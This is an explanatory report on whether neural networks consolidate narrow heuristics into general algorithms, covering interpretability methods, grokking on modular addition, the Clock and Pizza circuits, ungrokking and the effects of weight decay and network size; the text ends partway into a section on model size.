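# Do Neural Networks Replace Collections of Heuristics with General Algorithms as They Scale and Train?

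## What the question means and how it can be tested

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. Engineers choose the training examples, the network's layout and the measure of error, but not the method by which the trained network reaches its answers. Two networks with equal scores on a task may use quite different methods. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which method a network uses by studying its weights and internal activity.

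A neural network might solve a task with a single general procedure, of the kind a programmer would write, or with a large collection of narrow rules that each help with some inputs. It is an open question whether a general procedure replaces the narrow rules or the rules accumulate as networks get larger, train for longer or undergo further kinds of training. Researchers have fairly complete answers for a handful of small networks. For large language models, the text-predicting networks behind today's chatbots, the evidence is partial and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

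### Three ways to add two numbers

A network could add two whole numbers from 0 to 99 by storing the answers to all 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible questions. Memorization means storing answers to individual training examples without learning a rule that extends to new ones. If the training examples left out 47 + 38, a network that only memorized would have no stored answer for it.

A network could instead combine heuristics, which are simple internal rules that each respond to a limited pattern of inputs and push the output towards plausible answers. For 47 + 38, one heuristic responds to the last digits, 7 and 8, and raises the score of every answer that ends in 5, which is twenty of the possible sums from 0 to 198. Another responds to the rough size of the two numbers and raises every answer from 80 to 89. Only 85 is raised by both. A parity rule (odd plus even gives odd) is redundant if the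 last-digit rule is strong, since the last digit already determines parity, but it helps if that rule is weak. A bag of heuristics is a collection of many largely independent heuristics that together produce the answer, with no single procedure covering all inputs. Such a bag can get 47 + 38 right even if that sum wasn't in the training data. It can also make characteristic errors. For example, if the size rule wrongly favors 90 to 99, the output is 95, which is off by exactly ten.

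A general algorithm is a single procedure that gives correct answers over a whole class of inputs, including inputs absent from training. Column addition is an example. To add 47 and 38, you add 7 and 8, write 5 and carry 1, then add 4, 3 and the carried 1 and write 8. Repeating the same step works for numbers of any length.

A complete table, a well-tuned bag of heuristics and column addition all give the same answers on the 10,000 questions, so we can't distinguish them by their test scores. In the forum post *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), Zach Furman argues that a network with a memorized table and one with a real algorithm can compute the same function on a finite set of inputs, but we would still want to say they have learned different programs.

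The categories are less distinct than the example suggests. A table that stores each pair once, regardless of order, needs only 5,050 entries, but it uses the rule that order doesn't affect the sum. The last-digit rule is general in that it holds for every pair of whole numbers, but it leaves most of the answer undetermined. Column addition relies on a memorized table of the hundred one-digit sums. Real networks can be just as hard to classify. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) describes a small network, a one-layer version of the transformer design used in language models, that splits the addition of long numbers into parallel streams, one per digit, with different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits of the answer. The same network could be described as one algorithm in several parts or as a small collection of rules.

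There is also a mathematical reason to expect no sharp boundary between programs. Furman points out that a network's behavior changes smoothly as its weights change. If the weights move gradually from implementing one program to implementing another with one fewer subroutine, the behavior also shifts gradually, and there is no natural point at which the subroutine disappears. So it is better to ask questions of degree: how many separate pieces there are, how many inputs each piece serves, and how much the output depends on each piece.

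With that caution, this report distinguishes two directions of change, consolidation and accumulation. In consolidation, one general procedure takes over inputs that separate rules or memories used to handle, and those rules or memories stop affecting the output. In accumulation, the network adds new rules or skills while the old ones stay in use. A network that starts with the size rule and the last-digit rule has consolidated if it ends up using column addition and no longer depends on either rule. It has accumulated if it keeps using both and gains further rules for sums above 150. Intermediate outcomes are also possible, such as a network that has learned column addition but whose old rules still affect the output.

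### Size, training time and reinforcement learning

People who say that networks become more algorithmic "with scale" often run together three different changes.

Researchers study the effect of adding parameters (weights) by comparing a small network with a larger one trained separately, so nothing in the larger network has literally replaced anything in the smaller one. The comparison can show that the two networks learned different solutions, but not whether the larger one passed through the smaller one's solution during training.

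When a single network is trained for longer on the same objective, a general algorithm can literally replace a collection of heuristics within it. The best-known example is grokking, in which a network begins to generalize to unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. This does not establish that large language models do the same. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that the standard grokking experiments differ from language-model pretraining, the long first phase of training on text, in dataset size, the strength of weight decay (a penalty that continually shrinks the weights) and the number of passes over the data. Nobody has yet shown that the quantitative conclusions from these experiments apply to language models.

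Reinforcement learning after pretraining changes the objective. The model produces answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A higher score afterwards has at least two possible explanations: the model may have learned a new procedure, or it may use one from pretraining more often. AI companies also tend to change size, data and reinforcement learning all at once from one model to the next, so comparing successive products cannot show which change caused an improvement.

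### How researchers look inside a network

Researchers usually study a circuit, the subset of a network's components that carries out a particular computation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the arithmetic circuits of four language models. Their procedure shows how the main tools work.

Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to test which of the model's components matter to arithmetic. They gave the model a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", which it completes correctly with 158, and an unrelated prompt, "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. They recorded the activity of every component during the addition, then ran the subtraction again with one component's activity replaced by its recorded activity from the addition. If the probability of 158 falls, or that of 38 rises, that component matters to the calculation. They scored each component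 by the average of the two relative changes in probability and repeated the measurement over 100 prompts for each of the four arithmetic operations.

Ablation is a blunter method, in which the experimenter sets a component's output to zero, or fixes it at its average value, and checks what the network then does worse. The average is often better, because the rest of the network may never receive a zero from that component in normal operation, and the unfamiliar value may itself cause damage.

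Having picked out a circuit, one wants to know how much of the network's ability it accounts for. Faithfulness is the share of the whole network's performance on a task that a proposed circuit reproduces alone. Nikankin and colleagues fixed everything outside the circuit at its average and computed

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (whole network − everything ablated),

where each entry is the network's raw score for the correct answer divided by its highest raw score for any answer. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than a network with every component stuck at its average, and 1 means that it matches the full network. Their circuit for the model Llama3-8B reached 0.96, averaged over the four operations.

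That score is high, but it was measured only on prompts that the model already answered correctly, so it doesn't cover how the model makes errors. More importantly, faithfulness shows which parts of the model perform a computation, but not how they perform it. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96 could contain column addition or a thousand small rules. Telling these apart requires examining individual neurons to see which inputs each responds to and which answers it promotes.

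Redundancy also makes ablations hard to interpret, because networks often have several pathways to the same output. If ablating a component changes nothing, the component may be unused, or another may have compensated for it. Barez and colleagues report that a small circuit is rarely both necessary for a behavior (removing it degrades the behavior) and sufficient for it (the behavior survives when only the circuit is kept). They also report that circuits typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behavior. They recommend comparing every ablation with the ablation of an equal number of randomly chosen components.

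Researchers track change over time by repeating these measurements on checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training. An explanation that holds at one checkpoint may fail at the next, and Barez and colleagues describe cases in which an algorithm persists while the components that implement it change.

### Four tests

Claims of consolidation or accumulation come from very different experiments. Four questions make them comparable.

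1. Does one mechanism serve all the inputs? Ablate a component and see which questions go wrong. If only sums between 80 and 89 suffer, the component looks like a heuristic. Some care is necessary, because parts of an algorithm can have local effects as well: damage to the carrying step in column addition would spoil 47 + 38 and spare 42 + 31, and 45 percent of the 10,000 questions need a carry from the last digit. What counts is whether the affected inputs are the ones that a single procedure would route through that part.

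2. Do the earlier rules stop mattering? This takes at least two checkpoints. A new general circuit is only half of consolidation; the old rules must also lose their influence on the output. Finding the old components quiet is weak evidence by itself, since the same rule may have moved elsewhere in the network or may be waiting as a backup.

3. Does performance hold out of distribution, on inputs that differ systematically from the training examples? Success on 47 + 38 when training happened to omit it rules out pure memorization and nothing more, because a bag of heuristics would succeed too. Three-digit numbers are a harder test for a network trained on numbers below 100. Failure there is ambiguous, though. Llama3-8B reads each number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so larger numbers change the format of the input along with its difficulty. And where training and test examples together exhaust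 the possible inputs, there is no outside to test.

4. Does the trend continue with scale or training? One network at one moment shows a state, and a trend needs a series of checkpoints or of sizes. It can also turn around. Barez and colleagues cite experiments on artificial tasks in which the ability to learn from examples in the prompt appeared and later gave way to answers stored in the weights, while the training error was still falling.

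The first two questions relate directly to the definition of consolidation. Out-of-distribution performance is indirect evidence, but it is often the only evidence available for large models.

### Idealized agents and bags of heuristics

Much of the theory about how very capable machines would behave starts from idealized reasoners. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff formalized in the 1960s, makes predictions by considering every computer program that could have produced the data so far and giving more weight to shorter ones. AIXI extends it to an agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under those predictions. Neither can run on a real computer, but Furman observes that these ideas shaped attempts, especially within AI safety, to predict how machines more intelligent than humans would behave. Agents of this type have one procedure for forming beliefs and one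 for choosing actions, so anyone who knows the procedures and the goal can partly predict what the agent will do in a new situation.

Critics doubt that trained networks have this shape. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, another forum post, quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who wrote that systems trained by reinforcement learning look like "a grab bag of heuristics" that correlate well with high reward. Shah expected the heuristics to become more general as systems improved, but not to separate into an objective, a model of the world and a search over plans. This view is compatible with consolidation, since a network could do arithmetic with one clean algorithm and still have no single procedure for making choices. If Shah is right, what a system does in a new situation depends on which heuristics that situation triggers, and a theory of ideal agents is a poor guide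 to its behavior.

The two posts also state opposing expectations about learning. Furman's hypothesis is that deep learning works because it is a tractable kind of program synthesis, a search for simple programs, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. Part of the support comes from a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained the same image classifier on real labels and on random ones. It fit both, but it did well on new images only when trained on the real labels, so a network with ample room to memorize had found a better solution than memorizing when the data contained a pattern. On this view, a larger network gives the search more room and makes the simple program easier to reach, so consolidation should increase with scale. Furman admits that researchers have very rarely recovered a clean algorithm, and that nobody has a formal account of what a program is in a space of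 continuous weights.

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function learned from the training data. Its stronger claim, which the author holds with less confidence, is that learning ever more heuristics and ways to combine them is enough to reach human-level AI and beyond. The author concedes that the main weakness is that some versions of the claim are unfalsifiable, because any computation can be broken down into heuristics if you allow enough of them.

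The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Furman means by a program any composition of simple pieces that each take few inputs, and a large set of heuristics feeding into one another would qualify. They still disagree about whether the pieces are few and shared across inputs or numerous and separate, which experiments can test. The heuristics post warns that simple rules are easier for researchers to find than complicated structures, so they will be overrepresented in the evidence. Furman compares interpretability researchers to neuroscientists who probe the transistors of an old games console and would see a mess, even though the chip was built to run programs. Failing to find an algorithm in a large model is therefore weaker evidence against one than it seems. The answer has to depend mostly on cases where researchers did find an algorithm, and the clearest of these is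 a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock.

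## Modular addition: a general circuit replaces memorized answers

To add 5 and 6 modulo 7, you take the ordinary sum, 11, and subtract 7 to get 4. Only the numbers 0 to 6 occur, so a table with 49 entries covers every possible question. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on random parts of tables like this and tested them on the remaining entries. The tables covered addition, subtraction, division and several more unusual operations. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so a network had to learn any relation between numbers, such as 6 following 5, from the equations.

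Their most striking example was division modulo 97, with half of the equations in the training set. The network answered nearly all the training equations correctly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right. At 10,000 steps, it would have appeared to have only memorized the training equations. Power and colleagues called the late improvement grokking.

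This example is extreme. They left out weight decay and allowed ten times their usual number of steps to show how late generalization can begin. When they trained the network on a larger share of a table, accuracy on the training entries and on the held-back entries rose closer together in time. On some tables, the network did not generalize within the training budget. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it failed even with 95 percent of the entries to learn from.

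Power and colleagues found that in some networks trained on modular addition, the output weights arranged the numbers in a circle. This was a clue to what had changed inside the network, but they did not work out what the change was.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found how a network uses the circle. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network fitted the training pairs early and generalized after roughly 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set). They then examined the final weights to work out what method the network used.

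The method treats addition as rotation. If the numbers 0 to p − 1 are spaced equally around a circle, where p is the modulus, adding b means turning by b places, and sums of p or more wrap around automatically. The network works with the cosine and sine of each number's angle, which are the coordinates of its point on the circle. It uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency k, and on each circle consecutive numbers sit k places apart.

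1. A table of learned values, the embedding, turns each input number into coordinates. For a these are cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) at a few frequencies k, and b gets the same treatment.
2. The middle of the network multiplies and adds these coordinates to get those of the sum. It uses the school identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. The output weights give every candidate answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.
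4. The network adds up the scores from all its frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total is its answer.

For 5 + 6 modulo 7 at k = 1, adjacent places are a seventh of a turn apart, so 5 has the coordinates (−0.223, −0.975) and 6 has (0.623, −0.782). The first identity gives (−0.223 × 0.623) − (−0.975 × −0.782) = −0.901, and the second gives −0.434. These are the coordinates of 4. The scores are as follows.

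| Candidate answer c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **4** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 5 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer, 4, scores 1, and its neighbours, 3 and 5, each score 0.62. Adding the second frequency raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers its neighbours' scores to 0.40, so its lead grows from 0.38 to 1.60. Adding a third frequency, k = 3, would give the right answer a score of 3 and every wrong answer a score of −0.5.

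The extra frequencies matter much more when the circle holds many numbers. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's score of 1. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule it out. An answer that is off by sixteen scores above 0.96 on both, so the network needs another frequency, such as 52, to lower that answer's total score.

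Step 2 is hard for a network because most of its operations add numbers instead of multiplying them together. Nanda and colleagues traced part of the multiplication to attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. In two of the four attention heads, the amount of information moved and the information itself both vary with the input numbers as waves of the same frequency. Their product gives terms like cos x cos y.

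The evidence for this account is unusually good. A formula with a single frequency explains at least 85 percent of the variation in activity for 433 of the 512 neurons in the layer after attention. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the output scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output clearly raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 percent, so the rest of the output was slightly harming performance.

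### Before the jump in test accuracy

Nanda and colleagues knew which key frequencies the finished network used, so they defined two measures to look for them earlier in training. Restricted loss is the network's error after they delete everything except the key frequencies from its output scores. It falls as the general circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs after they delete only the key frequencies. It stays low as long as memorized answers are enough, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

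During the first 1,400 epochs, called the memorization phase, training loss and excluded loss fell together, while restricted loss and the loss on unseen pairs stayed high. The network was fitting its training pairs without the key frequencies.

From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, loss was flat on both the training pairs and the unseen pairs, but excluded loss was rising, restricted loss was starting to fall and the weights were shrinking. The network still gave the same answers to the training pairs, but it increasingly used the circuit to compute them. Nanda and colleagues call this phase circuit formation.

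Cleanup followed, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. The weights shrank sharply, excluded loss levelled off, and the loss on unseen pairs suddenly dropped. This sudden drop came after the network had built most of the general circuit. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) attribute the delay to noise from the memorized answers, which badly hampers the general circuit until cleanup. The accuracy of the restricted network supports this explanation, because removing the other frequencies let it generalize before the full network did. Nanda and colleagues think that weight decay drives the replacement, because the circuit fits the same training pairs with smaller weights than memorization needs.

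The two measures can be tracked only in hindsight, because they require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) also finds that the parts of the solution take shape at different times. In modular-addition networks, the last layer typically becomes visibly organized before the embedding settles.

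### A gradual handover

The forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* uses the results of Nanda and colleagues to argue that the same weights implement memorization and the general algorithm at once. According to the post, almost from the beginning, each training step improves the memorization a lot and the general circuit a little. The memorization accounts for nearly all the visible change in loss, so anyone watching only the loss would miss the general circuit developing. The post disputes a popular picture of the loss landscape, in which each point is one setting of the weights and the height is the loss. In that picture, memorization and the general algorithm are separate valleys, and the network sits in the first until it happens on a way into the second.

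The evidence supports the main point that the network moved gradually from one method to the other. For 8,000 epochs, excluded loss rose while restricted loss fell, which would not happen in an abrupt switch. The claim that the general circuit grows almost from the first step is less well supported, because Nanda and colleagues describe the final frequencies as unused during the first 1,400 epochs.

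Some theoretical work supports an early start, though. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simpler network, with two layers and no attention, and proves that several frequencies compete within each neuron during training. The frequency that starts with the largest magnitude and the best alignment between the neuron's input and output weights wins, so the random starting weights determine which frequencies the network will use. When part of the addition table was held back from training, a disturbed version of the same competition took place during memorization, and weight decay then removed the leftover noise in two further stages.

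A commenter on the post objected to the word "basin", arguing that if a basin contains only points that implement the same algorithm, the network enters a new one whenever it gains or loses a small piece of circuitry, and so passes through dozens during grokking. This dispute is mostly about terms, since both sides accept that the network moves from memorization to arithmetic piece by piece. Another commenter suggested that memorization comes first because a network can store answers one at a time, and each reduces the loss immediately, whereas the general circuit is of little use until all its parts roughly fit together. That seems plausible, but the commenter offered no experiment to test it.

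### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks reliably learn the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight and so can't help with multiplication. Both solved the task and placed the numbers on circles. The first added angles as described above, a method that Zhong and colleagues named the Clock. They named the second network's method the Pizza.

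The Pizza method averages the two input points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum, so the network can get the answer from the slice of the circle containing the midpoint. The network doesn't need to multiply the inputs, only to take absolute values, which standard neurons compute easily. The method has a weakness when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums, but their midpoints are all at the centre.

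In the formula, the weakness appears as an extra factor. The Pizza score is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is the Clock score multiplied by something that shrinks as a and b approach opposite points. For 5 + 6 modulo 7 at k = 1 the factor is 0.90, so little changes. For 1 + 4 it is only 0.22, and the right answer leads its neighbours by less than 0.09. At k = 2 the factor for 1 + 4 is 0.90 again. One circle is strong where the other is weak.

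Zhong and colleagues observed this in the trained Pizza network. When they kept only one circle of its embedding, overall accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and accuracy for particular differences between a and b fell to zero. Accuracy was 91.4 percent with three circles and 100 percent with six, while the Clock network reached 100 percent with three. The Pizza formula also fit the Pizza network better, explaining about 99 percent of the variation in the output scores on each of its three main circles, compared with about 75 percent for the Clock formula.

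Two fairly ordinary settings, attention strength and network width, determined which method a network learned. Zhong and colleagues varied attention strength continuously and found a sharp transition, with networks learning the Pizza below it and the Clock above it. The transition came at a higher attention strength in wider networks, so greater width favored the Pizza.

Zhong and colleagues also found many networks that fit neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that reached 100 percent on held-back pairs, only 34 percent had embeddings that passed their strict test for circles. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6 and 12 percent. Some embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which they left for later work to analyze.

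Two later papers argue that the variety is mostly superficial. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) fitted simple waves to the neurons of many networks, with one to four layers and various moduli, and concluded that all of them follow one abstract template. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouping the neurons by frequency and analyzing each group as a whole. In both networks, the inputs to a group of neurons formed the flat disc that the Pizza method predicts. The paper concludes that the true Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

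That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Zhong and colleagues' finding that the output scores depended strongly on a − b in one network and only weakly in the other. But Zhong's group measured the output scores, while the other group measured activity inside the first layer of neurons, and two networks could share a first stage and still differ later on. All of these researchers found that the network adds up scores from waves at several frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports such waves in a recurrent network, which handles its input one symbol at a time, and researchers have since reported similar waves in language models.

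### A vote among similar parts

The general algorithm is itself a sum of separate contributions, which raises the question of how it differs from a bag of heuristics. Each frequency scores every candidate answer, and the network picks the answer with the highest total. He and colleagues also found what they describe as majority voting among neurons that share a frequency, in a network that added modulo 23 with 512 neurons. Each neuron carried one frequency and gave a noisy signal, but the neurons at any one frequency had their waves shifted by evenly spread amounts, so most of the noise cancelled when the network added their signals.

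The resemblance is even stronger in McCracken and colleagues' account. In their template, each neuron responds to a scattered set of candidate answers that includes the right one, and the network finds the answer where the sets overlap. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A last-digit rule and a rough-size rule pick out 85 as the sum of 47 and 38 in much the same way.

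The Fourier circuit still differs from a collection of heuristics, however. Its parts share one formula, differ only in the value of k, and each take in every pair of inputs. With a prime modulus and perfect precision, a single Clock frequency would be enough, because only the right answer scores exactly 1. The other frequencies widen the margin between the right answer and the rest. A last-digit rule, by contrast, leaves many candidates even if the network applies it perfectly. The Pizza is an intermediate case, since one circle fails outright on some pairs and the network needs the other circles to answer those correctly.

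The circuit is also compact. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies it uses grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, while the number of pairs to memorize grows with the square of the modulus. This compactness depends on the network's design. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduces this to a handful.

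### How the case fares on the four tests

A single mechanism serves all the inputs, if "mechanism" means the whole set of frequencies. The neurons that Nanda and colleagues plotted respond in a regular pattern across the entire table, and restricting the output to the five frequencies improved the network's performance. Within a Pizza network, however, the individual circles specialize by the difference between a and b.

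This study answers the second question, whether the memorized answers stop mattering, more directly than most. Excluded loss is measured on exactly the pairs that the network had memorized. It rose during circuit formation, so the network no longer got even those pairs right without the key frequencies. No backup component could compensate, because the experimenters deleted the frequencies from the final scores.

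The third test, performance out of distribution, doesn't apply because the network has no symbol for 113 or any larger number. Its success on the 70 percent of pairs it never saw doesn't show that it could add with a different modulus, and step 1 suggests that it couldn't, since the embedding is a learned table of positions for these 113 numbers.

Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment from four other random starting points. All five networks finished memorizing by around epoch 1,400, though they generalized at different times. Every network they trained with weight decay that generalized used some version of the Fourier circuit, including two-layer networks and networks for other prime moduli. The network for addition modulo 113 generalized immediately when the training set contained 60 percent or more of the pairs, so in those runs the circuit had no established memorized solution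 to replace.

The effect of network size is mixed. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons' responses come closer to a single pure wave as networks get wider, but Zhong and colleagues found that deeper networks are less likely to arrange the numbers in clean circles.

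## Experiments that reverse or prevent grokking: data, weight decay and model size

If weight decay favors the general circuit for its smaller weights, as Nanda and colleagues think, then whether a network memorizes or generalizes should depend on how many answers it has to memorize. Memorizing a short list might need smaller weights than the circuit does, and a network that has already grokked might go back to memorizing if most of its training data were removed. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a theory and tested it in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*.

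### What memorization costs

Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large output scores from small weights. A network that answers every training example correctly can still reduce its loss by raising the scores of the right answers further above the rest, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay pushes the other way. Training minimizes the sum

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights),

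where α is the strength of the weight decay. If two circuits both answer the training examples correctly, training can lower this sum by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

If an experimenter adds one pair to a training set of 1,000, the general circuit already gives the right answer, so its weights can stay the same. A memorizing circuit has to store the new answer, and it needs larger weights to keep its scores as high as before. So only the memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows. It should be the more efficient circuit with a handful of examples, and the two should be equally efficient at some larger number, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. They expect grokking well above this size and permanent memorization well below it.

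Efficiency explains which circuit the network ends up using, but the delay also requires the general circuit to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues illustrated this by simulating two fixed lookup tables, one correct everywhere and the other correct only on the training data. Training could change only how strongly each table contributed to the output. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, the simulation reproduced grokking. When it was less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables were equally fast to learn, the delay disappeared. The simulation shows that these assumptions are enough to produce grokking, but it doesn't test whether real networks satisfy them.

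They therefore measured how large the weights had to be to produce a given output score in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. Some networks were trained on random answers, so they could only memorize. Others were trained on large training sets and relied almost entirely on the Fourier circuit. The required weight size grew with the number of examples in the memorizing networks but not in the general ones. However, it varied considerably with the random starting weights, so the critical training set size differs from run to run.

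### Taking data away after grokking

The theory implies that a network should lose the general circuit if training continues on fewer examples than the critical size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten runs at each of seven sizes. With small enough subsets, accuracy on the pairs removed from training fell from 100 percent to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining training pairs stayed perfect.

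Neural networks often forget an old task when they train on a new one, but here the experimenters only removed examples, all of which the general circuit answered correctly. At a given subset size, the networks lost almost the same amount of accuracy however strong the weight decay was. The theory predicts this, because the critical size depends on the relative efficiency of the two circuits and not on weight decay. Varma and colleagues also found ungrokking on many other modular and symbolic tasks, and for most of them the critical size was also unaffected by weight decay.

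This is strong evidence for the theory, and it also limits what we can conclude about consolidation from grokking. The network keeps using the general circuit only while there is enough data that memorizing it would require larger weights. With too little data, weight decay removes the general circuit it previously favored.

Near the critical size, both circuits might instead contribute to the output and produce intermediate accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. Their theory allows but does not require this, since training could also settle on one circuit. They trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly semi-grokked. One of their examples levelled off at 83 percent test accuracy.

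Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would eventually have generalized completely with more training. One run with 1,532 pairs reached about 55 percent test accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million and then rose to 100 percent as its weights suddenly shrank. They suspect that training had found a more efficient version of the general circuit.

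The critical size also depends on the weights a network starts with. Networks that began with the general circuit kept about 70 percent accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, but a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach that level. Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size "an oversimplified concept".

### Grokking without weight decay

The biggest gap in the theory, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, is that it doesn't explain why some networks grok without weight decay. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23, using 90 percent of the pairs and no weight decay. The network generalized late even though its weights were growing.

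They explain the delay by how much a network's features change, where features are the internal quantities that it computes from its input. If the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the output for an input x is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where ∇f(w₀, x) is the sensitivity of the output to each weight at the start. These sensitivities are fixed, so training can only combine the random features that the network began with. Researchers call this the lazy regime. It is often enough to fit the training examples, but the random features may suit the task badly. In the rich regime, the features themselves change. On this account, grokking happens when a network fits its training data in the lazy regime and learns useful features only later.

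Kumar and colleagues tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, a tiny change in the weights changes the output a lot, so the network can fit the data before its features change. A small constant forces the network to change its features to fit the data. Lowering the constant was enough to remove the delay in Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple linear models first, accordingly treats grokking as the result of a poor choice of starting weights.

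Weight decay is not necessary for grokking, but many networks fail to grok without it. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trace many of these failures to rounding errors. After a network has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its output scores by the same factor, which leaves its answers unchanged. The standard loss uses the exponentials of the scores. Once the right answer's score leads every other by about 17, the other exponentials are so small in comparison that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them away. The computed loss on that example is exactly zero, and the example no longer pushes the network towards the right answer.

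Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. Networks that had been stuck at chance on test pairs then grokked without weight decay, and their weights again grew. In another experiment, they encoded each number as a random string of 14 binary digits instead of giving each number its own input. This made the pairs harder to memorize, and accuracy on training and test pairs rose together.

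Growing weights rule out the simple claim that a network generalizes because its weights shrink, but training could still favor circuits that produce more output from the same weights, since such a circuit could become dominant while all the weights grow. Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent, the standard training method, slightly favors such circuits even without weight decay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) likewise describes a fast phase that fits the data with nearly fixed features and a much slower phase that reaches a better solution. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that the causal role of weight size is still unclear.

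Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, argue that grokking requires neither weight decay nor a strict minimum of data. They trained a network on arithmetic modulo 107, partly to imitate the output probabilities of a second network that had already grokked modulo 113. The first network generalized from 20 percent of the pairs, even without weight decay, while networks without a teacher did not generalize within 30,000 steps. But 20 percent is about 2,290 pairs, more than any of the training sets on which Varma and colleagues saw semi-grokking after millions of epochs, so the networks without a teacher may only have needed more training. The teacher's probabilities also carry information that the answers lack, so this result is little evidence about which circuit a network tends to learn from the answers alone.

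The efficiency and changing-features accounts of grokking mostly explain different things. Kumar and colleagues, who attribute grokking to changing features, explain the delay better and can remove it without changing the weight decay. Their account has no obvious explanation for ungrokking, in which a network starts with good features and loses them. Varma and colleagues used their efficiency account to predict ungrokking before they observed it.

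Weight decay still has a large effect on how quickly networks generalize. Song and Ye (2026) found in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* that the time to generalize was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay, so a hundredfold increase made generalization about ten times faster. Even with no weight decay, at least two of the six moduli had a network size at which all five runs fitted the training data before generalizing.

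### Larger networks also memorize faster

Song and Ye mainly studied how grokking depends on network size. They trained two-layer transformers on division modulo a prime, using half of the possible pairs. They varied the network's size by changing its embedding width, the number of values it uses to represent each symbol. The width ranged from 10 to 1,000 across the experiments. The main experiments covered ten primes from 97 to 139, with ten random seeds (starting points) for each combination of prime and width.

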